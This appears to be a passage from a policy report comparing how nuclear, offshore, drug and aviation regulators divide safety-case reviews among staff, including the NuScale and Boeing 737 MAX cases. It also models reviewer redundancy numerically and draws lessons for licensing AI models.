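HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) reports that the regulator charged about £2.6 million to assess submissions for 320 installations that were moving to new rules, or roughly £8,000 per installation. Most of the content had been assessed before, so assessing a first safety case should cost more.

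Specialists are also expensive. Energy Voice reported that HSE was trying to recruit 19 offshore inspectors, with salaries starting above £87,000 for some roles, such as well inspector. At that salary, £8,000 pays for about five weeks of one person's time before overheads, while the DeepMind review took about four person-months. The same article reports that HSE merged its offshore division into a wider energy division, alongside inspectors of mines and gas pipelines, and that unions argued this broke two of Cullen's recommendations. HSE replied that the merger had no effect on the total number of offshore specialists, which leaves open who manages them and what other work competes for their time.

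The evidence that the British system works is mostly opinion. Burger asked whether a safety case is the most effective way to manage major accident hazards offshore. Of those who answered, 20 of 21 from the industry agreed, as did 12 of 14 workers' safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. The groups are small, and nearly all the people in them work within the system. The one licensee who strongly disagreed complained that few people read the safety case.

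HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found evidence of a substantial fall in risk, based on figures from a limited number of safety cases. A licensee that wants its case accepted has a reason to produce favourable figures. Nine of the 21 companies in its management survey acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and most of the others credited Cullen's report. Both evaluations therefore give some support to the safety case regime, but neither the surveys nor the risk figures compare this way of staffing a review with any other.

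### One lead assessor in Australia

Australia's federal Department of Primary Industries and Energy once shared offshore safety regulation with State and Territory bodies known as Designated Authorities. An independent review for the federal government, published in 2001, found this framework too complicated to ensure effective regulation. A single national safety authority replaced it in 2005.

The new authority did not initially regulate well integrity. In August 2009 a well in the Montara field, off the north-west coast, blew out and leaked oil for more than ten weeks. A Northern Territory department oversaw the well. The official inquiry concluded that the company's practices were poor and that the department had little chance of discovering them because its oversight was so light. The inquiry recommended one regulator for safety, wells and the environment, and in 2012 the national authority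 became the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority, or NOPSEMA.

Montara is a reason to worry about dividing responsibility between authorities, but it does not prove that a single authority is better. A single authority could have missed the same faults if it had checked wells as lightly as the Territory department did.

NOPSEMA assigns each safety case to a lead assessor with a team. Under its *Assessment Policy* (2024), the lead assessor sets the scope, manages the work and deals with the licensee, while team directors review the findings. Its *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) also makes the lead assessor responsible for judging whether the case is adequate. This arrangement resembles the core team described earlier, although the policies do not specify whether team members read the whole case or only their own parts.

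The team checks the whole case in general terms and certain legal requirements in detail, such as the requirement that the licensee identify every hazard that could cause a major accident. For a new case or a five-yearly revision, it also examines at least three topics closely. Where possible, at least two of these concern specific major accidents.

NOPSEMA's assessors generally assume that the information in a safety case is correct, though they can take other current information into account. The authority inspects installations afterwards, and an inspector on an oil platform can look at the equipment. The assumption would be harder to defend for an AI developer's account of its own training. Anthropic corrected its account to METR only because METR questioned the first answer.

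NOPSEMA has 90 days to notify the licensee of its decision on a new case and 30 days for a revised one. If it cannot decide in that time, it can tell the licensee so before the deadline and propose another timetable. It normally asks for more information no more than twice on a new case and once on a revision. If the case is still inadequate, NOPSEMA prefers refusal to further questions. The licensee normally gets up to 180 days to change a case that NOPSEMA proposes to reject. NOPSEMA attaches conditions to an acceptance only in exceptional circumstances, which discourages assessors from approving a weak case on the promise of later improvements. It also gives them less room to permit a narrower use than the licensee asked for, which might be a sensible outcome for an AI model.

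Assessment teams at NOPSEMA refer significant decisions to a Compliance Committee. NOPSEMA's examples are all refusals, including those that could delay a project and attract attention from the media or a minister. This second review may prevent some mistaken refusals. If teams follow the examples closely, an equally doubtful acceptance will not get the same scrutiny.

Australian Government (2024) describes a new design notification scheme meant to get licensees to consult NOPSEMA earlier, while they are still designing an installation. NOPSEMA's two policies give no team sizes and no evidence on how often assessors accept a case they should have refused.

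### The FDA's review divisions

A company's application to the FDA to sell a new drug serves a similar purpose to a safety case, though the FDA does not call it one. In it, the company argues from evidence that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a specified use in specified patients.

A drug application to the FDA goes to a review division that specialises in a group of diseases. A physician reads the clinical trials and a statistician checks the analysis. Pharmacologists and toxicologists examine what the drug does in animals and people, and chemists and other specialists judge whether the company can manufacture it reliably. Some of these reviewers, including the statisticians and manufacturing specialists, belong to other offices and report to managers there, so the FDA's ordinary review is largely matrixed. A project manager in the division keeps the review on schedule.

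The FDA's statisticians usually receive the trial data patient by patient, so they can rerun the company's analysis or try a different one. This is a much stronger check than reading the company's summary, and it corresponds to rerunning an AI developer's tests. It does not make up for data the company never collected.

Each discipline writes its own review, which a senior colleague in the same field usually checks. A cross-discipline team leader, often a physician, then weighs the findings together and recommends approval or refusal. As at ONR, a different person makes the decision. The division's director signs it for most applications, and the director of the office above the division normally signs it for a drug whose active ingredient is new to the US market.

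The FDA first takes 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it then aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Counted from submission, these targets are about twelve months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. The FDA agrees the targets with the industry, whose fees pay for much of the work.

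Review teams have no fixed size. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it publishes the main reviews and the names of staff who took part and agreed to be identified, so outsiders can count the named staff for each drug and see where reviewers from different disciplines disagreed. The agency also reports how often it meets its deadlines, which is evidence of speed. Testing whether dividing the work by discipline produces better decisions would require comparing it with another way of reviewing similar drugs.

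| Regulator | Who reads | Who joins the findings | Who decides | How many people | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONR (UK nuclear) | Specialist inspectors, by sampling | Lead inspector | Superintending inspector or delivery lead | No standard number; at least two extra consultees for exceptional decisions | Typically three months per request; years for a new reactor design |
| Offshore Major Accident Regulator (UK) | Topic assessors, with 16 topic templates | Assessment manager | A separate decision-maker | No standard number; four kinds of manager above the assessors | 180 days for production installations, 90 for others |
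| NOPSEMA (Australia) | Assessment team; at least three topics in depth for a new case | Lead assessor | Lead assessor judges adequacy; directors review; a committee considers significant decisions | No standard number | 90 days for a new case, 30 for a revision; extensions possible |
| FDA (US medicines) | Reviewers from each discipline | Cross-discipline team leader | Division director, or office director for new active ingredients | No standard number; names published for some approvals | Targets of about 12 months (standard) or 8 months (priority) for new active ingredients |

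## What goes wrong when a review is divided among offices?

Official reports describe in detail what happened when two American agencies each divided the review of a new design among several offices. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff who reviewed the NuScale reactor sometimes put too much effort into parts that mattered little to its safety. At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the offices that approved the Boeing 737 MAX had different pieces of information about MCAS, a flight-control function involved in two crashes. In both cases the company also gave the regulator incomplete information, so dividing the review explains only part of the problems.

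### NuScale's 42 months

NuScale Power applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small reactor that cools its core by natural circulation. The NRC scheduled 42 months for the review and finished on time in August 2020. A group of its staff then asked colleagues and managers who had worked on the review what they had learned, and received more than 40 comments. *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) presents the group's conclusions.

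The NRC had carried out a matrixed review, with the application divided among divisions and branches. The group found that reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole design, which contributed to some of them spending more effort on a topic than its risk justified. They could have used NuScale's risk assessment to decide where to concentrate, but NRC staff and NuScale were still trying to agree on the risk information while the rest of the review was under way.

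The group's main example is electric power. Reviewers normally examine a reactor's power supply closely, because most reactors need electricity to keep the core cool in an emergency. NuScale's design was the first that needed neither safety-grade electrical power nor power from the grid to stay safe. To confirm this, reviewers had to examine the emergency systems, the controls and the accident analyses, which other chapters covered. The usual review of the electric-power chapter would therefore not have been effective until several of those chapters were complete.

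In the hypothetical licence application, the safeguards reviewer likewise needs the capability reviewer's findings to decide how thoroughly to test. If the two start on the same day and report to different managers, the safeguards reviewer has to guess how much testing is needed.

NuScale also complained to the NRC that its reviewers interpreted the word "credible" differently from one another. Many NRC requirements refer to "credible" events, but no rule defines the term. NuScale said the differences made the review longer and more expensive, even when the event in question was extremely unlikely. The staff agreed that the term had no definition, but declined to write a general one because what counts as credible can depend on the design. NuScale had an obvious interest in a definition that excluded more events, but the word "attacker" caused the same kind of trouble in the invented application.

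The division of work was only one of four problems the group described. Another was that NuScale applied before it had finished the design. It was still doing required calculations for the piping while the NRC reviewed the application. It also had not finished testing a new valve in the emergency cooling system, and the test results led to numerous design changes during the review. The NRC tracked 29 "highly challenging issues", some of which arose because the design or its supporting evidence was incomplete.

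The other two problems were how the staff requested information and how the NRC estimated and tracked the cost of the work. NuScale missed the agreed 60-day limit for about 30% of its answers to questions on the main application. The NRC did not estimate how much time each of the four problems added, so there is no way to tell how many of the 42 months came from dividing the review.

The group judged efficiency by the length of the review and the staff hours it took. It reported wasted effort but no hazards that reviewers had missed as a result of working in separate branches. This is weak evidence that they missed nothing, because the group was not repeating the safety review. The waste still matters because delaying a safe design counts as a false rejection. NuScale put the total cost of preparing the application and completing the review at more than half a billion dollars.

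### The smaller teams that followed

For later designs, the group recommended a small interdisciplinary team that would start work before the company applied. Its members would be experts in the parts of the design that were new or most risky. They would work out which parts depended on each other, advise on whether the application was complete enough to accept, and track design changes. A lead project manager would coordinate the team and deal with the applicant and the other technical reviewers.

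This proposal adds a core team to a matrixed review and keeps the specialist branches. It leaves a gap because the lead project manager coordinates the work but is not answerable for a judgement on the whole case, which is the lead reviewer's job.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the NRC's preparations in *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023). The report describes new dedicated review teams, meant to keep the same staff on an application throughout. GAO also found that the NRC had no way of telling whether its recruitment and retention incentives worked, which matters because a team can't provide continuity if its members leave halfway through.

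By November 2024 the NRC had results from its core-team reviews, and managers described the reviews to the agency's commissioners at a public meeting, transcribed in *Strategic Programmatic Overview of the Operating Reactors and New Reactors Business Lines* (2024). The reviews included those of Kairos Power's Hermes test reactor; Hermes 2, a follow-up project at the same site; a research reactor cooled by molten salt, which Abilene Christian University applied to build; and TerraPower's Kemmerer Unit 1, a commercial power plant. The table compares these reviews with NuScale's.

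| Application | What the company wanted | Form of review | Length of safety review | Staff effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale | Certification of a power reactor design | Matrixed | 42 months, as scheduled | Exceeded early internal estimates |
| Hermes | Permit to build a test reactor | Core team | 18 months, against 21 scheduled | Below the first estimate |
| Hermes 2 | Permit to build a follow-up to Hermes | Core team | 10 months | Less than expected |
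| Abilene Christian University | Permit to build a research reactor | Core team | 21 months | Below the first estimate |
| Kemmerer Unit 1 | Permit to build a commercial plant | Core team | 27 months planned, against a generic 36 | No figure given |

The first Hermes review took less than half as long as NuScale's, but the applications were very different. Hermes applied for a construction permit, which can be based on a preliminary design because the NRC reviews the plant again before it may operate. NuScale had to prove more because it applied for a certification, which settles most questions about the design in advance. Hermes is also a test reactor, and test and research reactors are much smaller than commercial plants and usually have less radioactive material to release.

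The two Hermes reviews are more alike. Core teams carried out both, but the second took 44% less time than the first, which the staff attributed to information and experience from the first review. The NRC also planned only 24 months for a second NuScale design, compared with its generic schedule of 42 months, partly because the design resembled the one the staff had already approved. Comparing a first application with a repeat could therefore make almost any new way of organising reviewers look successful.

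The NRC made other changes at the same time. Jeremy Bowen, who directed the division responsible for advanced reactors, credited core teams along with more audits, shorter written findings and better use of data. He also called early discussions with applicants one of the most influential factors. NuScale had also talked to the NRC before applying, and sent it an analysis of unusual features as early as 2012. But its description of the emergency cooling valves in the first meetings left out the part that later caused trouble. The quality of early discussions probably matters more than whether they take place.

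Abilene Christian University's application is perhaps the most useful comparison, because its design also changed during the review. Bowen said the change had little effect on the schedule. A core team should cope well with a late change, since its members already know which other parts the change might affect. However, Bowen did not say how large the change was, and a research reactor has fewer systems that a change could affect.

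Staff hours would be a better comparison than months, because a regulator can shorten a review by assigning more people to it. The managers gave no hours for Hermes or Kemmerer, but they gave a target of at most 14,000 hours for renewing an existing plant's licence. That is about eight people working full time for a year, or about 24 times the effort spent on the outside review of DeepMind's safety case.

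At the same meeting, Michelle Rome, chief of one of the NRC's environmental review branches, praised matrix staffing. The environmental reviewers had moved to five branches whose staff could work on different kinds of application, and she said that this helped them share lessons and handle surges in work. The arrangement differs from NuScale's matrixed review, where nobody connected the parts early enough, but it shows why regulators keep pools of specialists. If a core team keeps a scarce expert for 18 months, other teams can't use that expert.

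All of this evidence concerns speed and cost. The managers said that safety had not suffered, but a construction permit is issued years before a reactor has an operating record, so a fast review would still look like a success today even if the core team had missed a serious fault in the design.

In April 2026 the NRC announced a larger change. Its *Changes Ahead* page describes a new Office of Advanced Reactors and a plan to combine licensing and inspection within each line of business, with a single point of accountability. The NRC wanted the new structure in place by mid-summer. The page gives aims but no results. Even if the office opened on time, it has existed for only a few months, and the shortest review in the table took ten months. The reorganisation also creates a new boundary between advanced and operating reactors, which need some of the same specialists.

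### How MCAS reached separate groups at the FAA

Boeing applied in 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA approved it in March 2017. Two 737 MAXs then crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing the 346 people on board.

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, is software that pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds to improve handling near a stall, and this version was much more aggressive. In both crashes, MCAS appears to have responded to false readings from a sensor measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air.

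After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA set up a Joint Authorities Technical Review with an independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. None of the FAA's members had worked on the plane's certification. The group published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) after about five months. Members could make recommendations without reaching a consensus, so some recommendations may reflect the views of only a few people. The FAA had also asked the group to consider maintenance, but the group had no maintenance expert, so it gave no verdict and recommended a separate study.

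The group found that the FAA had some information about MCAS, but it was fragmented and had gone to "disconnected groups", which made the function's effects hard to recognise. The group believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for settling a difficult point with the manufacturer. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The group made this judgement after the crashes, when everyone knew what to look for.

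Three groups within the FAA needed to understand MCAS. Certification engineers judged whether the design met the rules, flight-test staff flew the aircraft, and the Aircraft Evaluation Group considered how airline pilots would use it and what training they needed. The flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving the level of pilot training told the Department of Transportation's Inspector General that they did not know about the change.

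Shortly after the change, an FAA official agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals and training materials. The official later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the change (Insurance Journal, 2020). Several certification engineers said they first saw a full picture of how MCAS worked in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

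These gaps were dangerous because the engineering and training questions depended on each other. Boeing assumed a pilot would notice a malfunction within one second and respond within another three. In those four seconds, MCAS would move the stabiliser by just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these times. It cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

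The Aircraft Evaluation Group might have questioned the assumption, since it was responsible for assessing how crews would respond. But it didn't know enough about MCAS to see what a failure would mean for an airline crew. The FAA then accepted manuals that left MCAS out. A pilot who has never heard of a system is less likely to recognise its failure in one second, so omitting it from the manuals weakened an assumption the engineering analysis relied on.

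The FAA did once raise a concern about the whole aircraft. In a formal exchange, it told Boeing that the changes from the previous model might together require more pilot training than Boeing had proposed. Boeing replied that earlier projects offered no precedent and that the FAA's guidance did not require anyone to consider cumulative effects. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016. A core team might have pressed the concern more forcefully, but it would have been working under the same guidance.

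### Boeing's documents and the FAA's rules

Even a single reviewer who had read everything Boeing submitted would have struggled. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous model, so the description of MCAS was spread over several of them. Boeing did not update some of the documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It gave the FAA a summary of its hazard analysis and kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal files. The safety analyses also arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

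The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from these documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. However, the group did not see the contents of Boeing's briefings to FAA staff, so it could not establish exactly what Boeing had told them in person. The Inspector General found that Boeing had submitted no certification documents detailing the change, American Machinist reports. The FAA did not give MCAS special attention because Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system.

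This problem could also affect the small team that the NRC's staff recommended, because its members would be chosen according to what was new or risky in a design. If the company describes a new function as a minor adjustment, the regulator may choose the wrong experts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that MCAS differed in important ways from an earlier version on a Boeing tanker aircraft, and that Boeing should have told the FAA that these differences were new.

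The FAA's rules narrowed the review further. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the manufacturer had to show that the changed parts, and any parts affected by the changes, met the requirements. The sensor that measured the wing's angle affected MCAS, but it had not changed since the previous model and MCAS did not affect it. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that the FAA also examine parts that affect a change.

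A regulator of AI models could make the same mistake, because developers often combine a new model with older tools and safeguards. Suppose a company connects a more capable model to a web-browsing tool that reviewers approved two years earlier. The tool is unchanged, but the new model may be able to use it for attacks the old model could not carry out. A review that covers only the new model and the parts it changes could leave out the tool.

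### Too few engineers

The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. It had only two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of them had little experience. Boeing had about 1,500 people in the organisation that carried out certification tasks on the FAA's behalf. Such delegation is common in aviation because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the technology.

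The FAA initially let Boeing's organisation accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and later handed over more. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS at first, then delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider extensive delegation unsafe as long as the regulator stays involved, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The group believed that more involvement by the FAA would probably have led to a safer design.

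Poor communication may have made the delegation worse. The people deciding which documents to keep needed to know how important MCAS had become, but the certification engineers did not have that information. Boeing's procedures were another obstacle because they required its engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf to try to settle difficult questions within their own organisation before taking them to the agency's experts.

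### Which faults a core team could have fixed

The official investigations blame both Boeing and the FAA. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. The Department of Transportation Inspector General's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

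One way to separate the faults is to imagine that the FAA had reviewed the MAX with one core team of engineers, test pilots and training specialists, and that everything else had stayed the same. The last column in the table is an untested inference from the official findings.

| Fault | Kind of fault | Would a core team have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test staff knew about the extended MCAS, but key certification engineers and training reviewers did not | Team structure | Probably, if members shared what they learned |
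| The engineering analysis and the training decision rested on each other | Team structure | Probably, if one person had to reconcile them |
| Boeing did not update its documents or describe MCAS in one place | Disclosure | Only if a member noticed the gap and asked |
| The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme | Staffing | No, because a core team also needs enough experts |
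| The FAA handed the MCAS safety documents to Boeing | Delegation | Perhaps, if the team had recognised their importance |
| The rules left an unchanged sensor outside the review | Scope of the review | Only if the team had the power to look further |

The first row is the clearest case against dividing the review. The FAA already had the crucial information, so Boeing's silence doesn't fully explain why the certification engineers lacked it. A short meeting between the flight-test staff and the other two groups might have been enough to pass it on, and would at least have given the engineers a reason to ask Boeing for the missing details.

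One disaster does not show that dividing a review usually fails. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's certification process with a major part in an exemplary safety record. Over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and specialist offices had approved many of those aircraft. The old arrangement may have worked well while aircraft systems were simple enough to examine one at a time. The group thought that examining them separately was becoming harder as systems grew more complex and interacted more.

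AI models are closer to the complex end of that range. A developer can change a model's behaviour across many tasks with one round of training, so the reviewers of its capabilities, safeguards and security would all need to know about the change.

### What changed after the crashes

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, and the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs and restricts what the FAA may delegate before it has checked manufacturers' assumptions about pilots. It also requires the FAA to convene an interdisciplinary project team when a company applies for approval of a new type of airliner. Making these changes together is sensible, but it will be difficult to tell which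 of them improves later reviews.

The Inspector General's audit followed in February 2021 with 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported the auditors' view that much work remained. By mid-2026, more than seven years after the second crash, the Department of Transportation OIG still listed two recommendations as open. One was to update the rule on changed aircraft to cover new technology in existing models. The other was to give the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which had judged pilot training without understanding MCAS, clear procedures for its part in certification. These would include formal records of what it approves and more consistent practice between its offices.

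## When does adding reviewers reduce errors?

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required each FAA review to include experts from more disciplines, and the NRC's staff recommended something similar for reactors. Extra reviewers help if they notice different faults and if one correct objection can stop an approval. They help much less if they tend to miss the same faults, and three reviewers who decide by majority vote can be worse at finding faults than any one of them alone. Some arithmetic shows how large these effects could be, though all its error rates are invented because the regulators' manuals give no real ones.

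### One specialist or three less expert reviewers

Suppose some safety cases contain a fatal flaw, meaning the system is not safe enough, and the rest are sound. A specialist finds the flaw in 70% of the flawed cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound ones. Three less expert reviewers, judging independently of one another, each find the flaw in 40% of the flawed cases and also raise a false alarm on 10% of the sound ones.

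If any one of the three reviewers can block approval, a flaw gets through only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so together they catch 78% of flaws. But any one of them can also raise a false alarm, so they block 27% of sound cases. If blocking takes a majority vote, the rule one FDA council uses, they block only 35% of flawed cases and 3% of sound ones. In 43% of flawed cases, only one reviewer spots the flaw and is outvoted.

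The table applies these rates to 100 applications, of which 10 have a fatal flaw. It includes a pair of specialists for comparison.

| Reviewers and rule | Flaws found | False alarms | Flawed cases approved (of 10) | Sound cases refused (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 70% | 10% | 3.0 | 9 |
| Three less expert, any one can block | 78% | 27% | 2.2 | 24 |
| Three less expert, majority needed to block | 35% | 3% | 6.5 | 3 |
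| Two specialists, either can block | 91% | 19% | 0.9 | 17 |

Under a blocking rule, the three reviewers approve 0.8 fewer flawed cases than one specialist but refuse 15 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than about 18 times as much harm as a false rejection. Under a majority rule, the three do better than the specialist only if a false acceptance does less than about twice as much harm. Between those ratios, the specialist does better than the three under either rule.

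A regulator that fears a disaster may well put the ratio above 18. Hiring a second specialist, if it can find one, would then be better still, because two specialists make fewer errors of both kinds than the three weaker reviewers. The threshold of 18 depends on how many applications are flawed. It would fall to about 2 if half of them were, and a regulator of a new technology has no good way of knowing the true share.

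### Approval in series and in parallel

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general theory behind such comparisons in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), which compares two ways of screening projects when everyone who judges them makes mistakes. In series, a project needs approval from one office and then from another. In parallel, a project that one office rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough. "Parallel" here means that there are separate routes to approval, not that the offices work at the same time.

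If each office approves a given project with probability p, two offices in series approve it with probability p², and two in parallel with probability p(2 − p). The difference is 2p(1 − p), the chance that the two offices disagree. It is positive for both good and bad projects, so offices in series accept fewer bad projects and reject more good ones than offices in parallel.

The choice therefore depends on what the regulator should do when reviewers disagree. Two of the hypothetical specialists would disagree about roughly 20 of the 100 applications, 16 of them sound and 4 flawed. Refusing all 20 makes sense if accepting a flawed application does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. ONR applies a series rule to its exceptional decisions, which go ahead only if all the consultees agree.

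A parallel arrangement could arise for AI without anyone planning it. Suppose two countries each rely on one specialist who finds 70% of flaws, and a developer rejected in one country can get a licence in the other and serve customers worldwide from there. A flawed model would then reach the market 51% of the time, compared with 30% if only one country could license it.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also analysed committees, in which every member evaluates every project and a set number must approve. They found that a simple majority is the best rule in the special case where members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and approving every project would break even on average. The three less expert reviewers do not meet the first condition, since they approve 60% of flawed safety cases but reject only 10% of sound ones. A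 regulator with much to lose from a flawed model should therefore require more than a simple majority.

A unanimous committee and a series of offices apply the same standard, but the series takes less work because later reviewers don't read cases that an earlier one has refused. At the rates above, three reviewers in series would do about 264 readings for 100 applications, compared with 300 for a committee. The saving is small because most applications are sound and go through every stage. But the series takes longer, and delay counts as a false rejection in licensing.

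Findings are also less useful when they come late. Independent teams once reviewed American military space launches, and Crosslink, a magazine about the space industry, describes these teams as large, temporary and often late to report. By the time they raised a significant issue, the options for dealing with it were few and expensive. The Air Force largely dropped these reviews in the mid-1990s to save money. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, kept its own reviews and set up a Mission Assurance Team in 1997.

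### How reviewers respond to being one of several

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers behave the same way however many colleagues they have. Sah and Stiglitz dropped this assumption in part of their 1985 paper and let each office choose how strict to be. They found that offices in series sensibly set a lower bar than offices in parallel, because each knows that another office also checks the project. But if knowing that two others can block lowers each weaker reviewer's detection rate from 40% to 30%, the three together find 66% of flaws, fewer than the specialist finds alone.

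In one fully solved example, letting offices adjust how strict they were changed which arrangement did better. When most projects were bad, the parallel arrangement earned more, because its offices had become strict and a good project rejected by one office could still be accepted by another. A bad project in this example lost only as much as a good one gained, so the result does not carry over to a technology whose failures could be catastrophic.

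Political scientists have studied the same problem in government. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, pointed out that earlier work on duplicate agencies took their behaviour as given. In his model, the agencies choose how hard to work, and their aims may conflict with those of the politician who assigns the task.

Sah and Stiglitz also assume that reviewers pass on only a yes or a no, but real reviewers can explain their objections, and someone else can check them. Suppose the three weaker reviewers send any objection to a specialist, who upholds it in 90% of flawed cases and 20% of sound ones. The team then finds 71% of flaws, the same as the lone specialist, and raises false alarms in 5% of sound cases, half the specialist's rate. This works only if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. That is probably true of a missing test record, but less so of a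 dispute about whether practice exercises resemble real attacks.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The most important assumption in these calculations is that reviewers judge independently. Suppose that half the time the three weaker reviewers share one judgement, perhaps because they relied on the same misleading test report. In those cases they find 40% of flaws, as one reviewer would. Under the blocking rule, they then find 59% of flaws overall, well below the specialist's 70%.

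A large enough group of independent reviewers could be almost infallible, even if each reviewer is weak. If 20 of the weaker reviewers assessed each case, and the regulator refused any case to which at least five objected, this would catch 95% of flaws with 4% false alarms. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, discusses an engineering theorem with the same implication, that enough unreliable parts can make a completely reliable system. He notes that complete reliability takes infinitely many parts, and so an infinite cost.

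Shared judgement limits this benefit even if cost is not a constraint. If the 20 reviewers share one judgement half the time, they find 67% of flaws. Adding more such reviewers could never raise that above 70%, the share that one specialist finds alone.

Reviewers of an AI safety case are prone to making the same mistakes because they read the same documents from the developer, rely on many of the same tests, and may have trained or worked in the same few places. When Boeing left details of MCAS out of its submissions to the FAA, more engineers reading those submissions would have missed them too. An extra reviewer is more likely to catch errors the others missed if they can question the developer's staff or run different tests than if they only read the same documents.

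A series of approvals can fail, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. A joint in one of its booster rockets failed, and all seven people on board died. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) used NASA's structure before and after the accident to extend the theory of redundancy, which deals with duplicate safeguards, to both false acceptances and false rejections. Heimann's later *Acceptable Risks* compared NASA with the FDA's handling of new AIDS drugs, where a refusal could also lead to deaths.

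NASA held a Flight Readiness Review before each launch. According to an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, the records of these reviews set out the arguments for accepting each flight's risks. *The Challenger Accident*, a history of the role of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reports that several engineers there had worried early on about the design of the joint and its seals. The center's staff later maintained that they had studied the joints carefully, concluded that they were not hazardous, and told senior shuttle officials so.

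A senior official who receives only the reviewers' conclusion cannot check it independently, so the official's approval adds hardly any chance of catching an error. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which investigated the loss of the space shuttle in 2003, reports that before the Challenger accident NASA typically treated safety, reliability and quality assurance as one function, although they are distinct disciplines. NASA may therefore have had fewer than three separate checks.

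Adding people can make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan proposed three ways extra guards might reduce security: one error could disable several safeguards at once, each guard could leave the work to the others, or the organisation could take more risks because it felt protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system and found support for two of the three, including the shared error. The simulation shows that these two mechanisms can reduce security, but not how often they do so in practice.

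### Dividing the case by field

The calculations above treat the safety case as one document that everyone reads. Suppose instead that the invented licence application has one fatal flaw, which is equally likely to be in its capability, safeguards or security part. Also suppose that a reader finds 80% of flaws in their own field and 30% of flaws outside it.

One person who reads everything finds 47% of flaws, the average of 80% in their own specialty and 30% in each of the other two. Three specialists who each read only their own part find 80%. If all three read everything and any of them can block approval, they find 90%, because a flaw is missed only when one expert and two outsiders all miss it. Dividing the work looks very efficient by this measure, since the three specialists together read no more pages than the single reader.

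But three people who read only their own parts miss every flaw that lies between parts, such as two reports that use "attacker" for different people. Suppose a quarter of fatal flaws lie between parts, and anyone who reads the whole case has a 30% chance of finding one. The table adds a fourth arrangement, in which a lead reviewer with no expertise in any particular part also reads the whole case.

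| Who reads what | Parts read in total | Flaws found within a part | Flaws found between parts | Flaws found overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 3 | 47% | 30% | 43% |
| Three specialists read their own parts | 3 | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| The same three, plus a lead who reads everything | 6 | 86% | 30% | 72% |
| Three specialists all read everything | 9 | 90% | 66% | 84% |

The divided review still does better than the single reader here. That would change only if more than about 53% of fatal flaws lay between parts rather than within them. Nobody knows the real share for AI models, but it could be high because the parts depend on each other.

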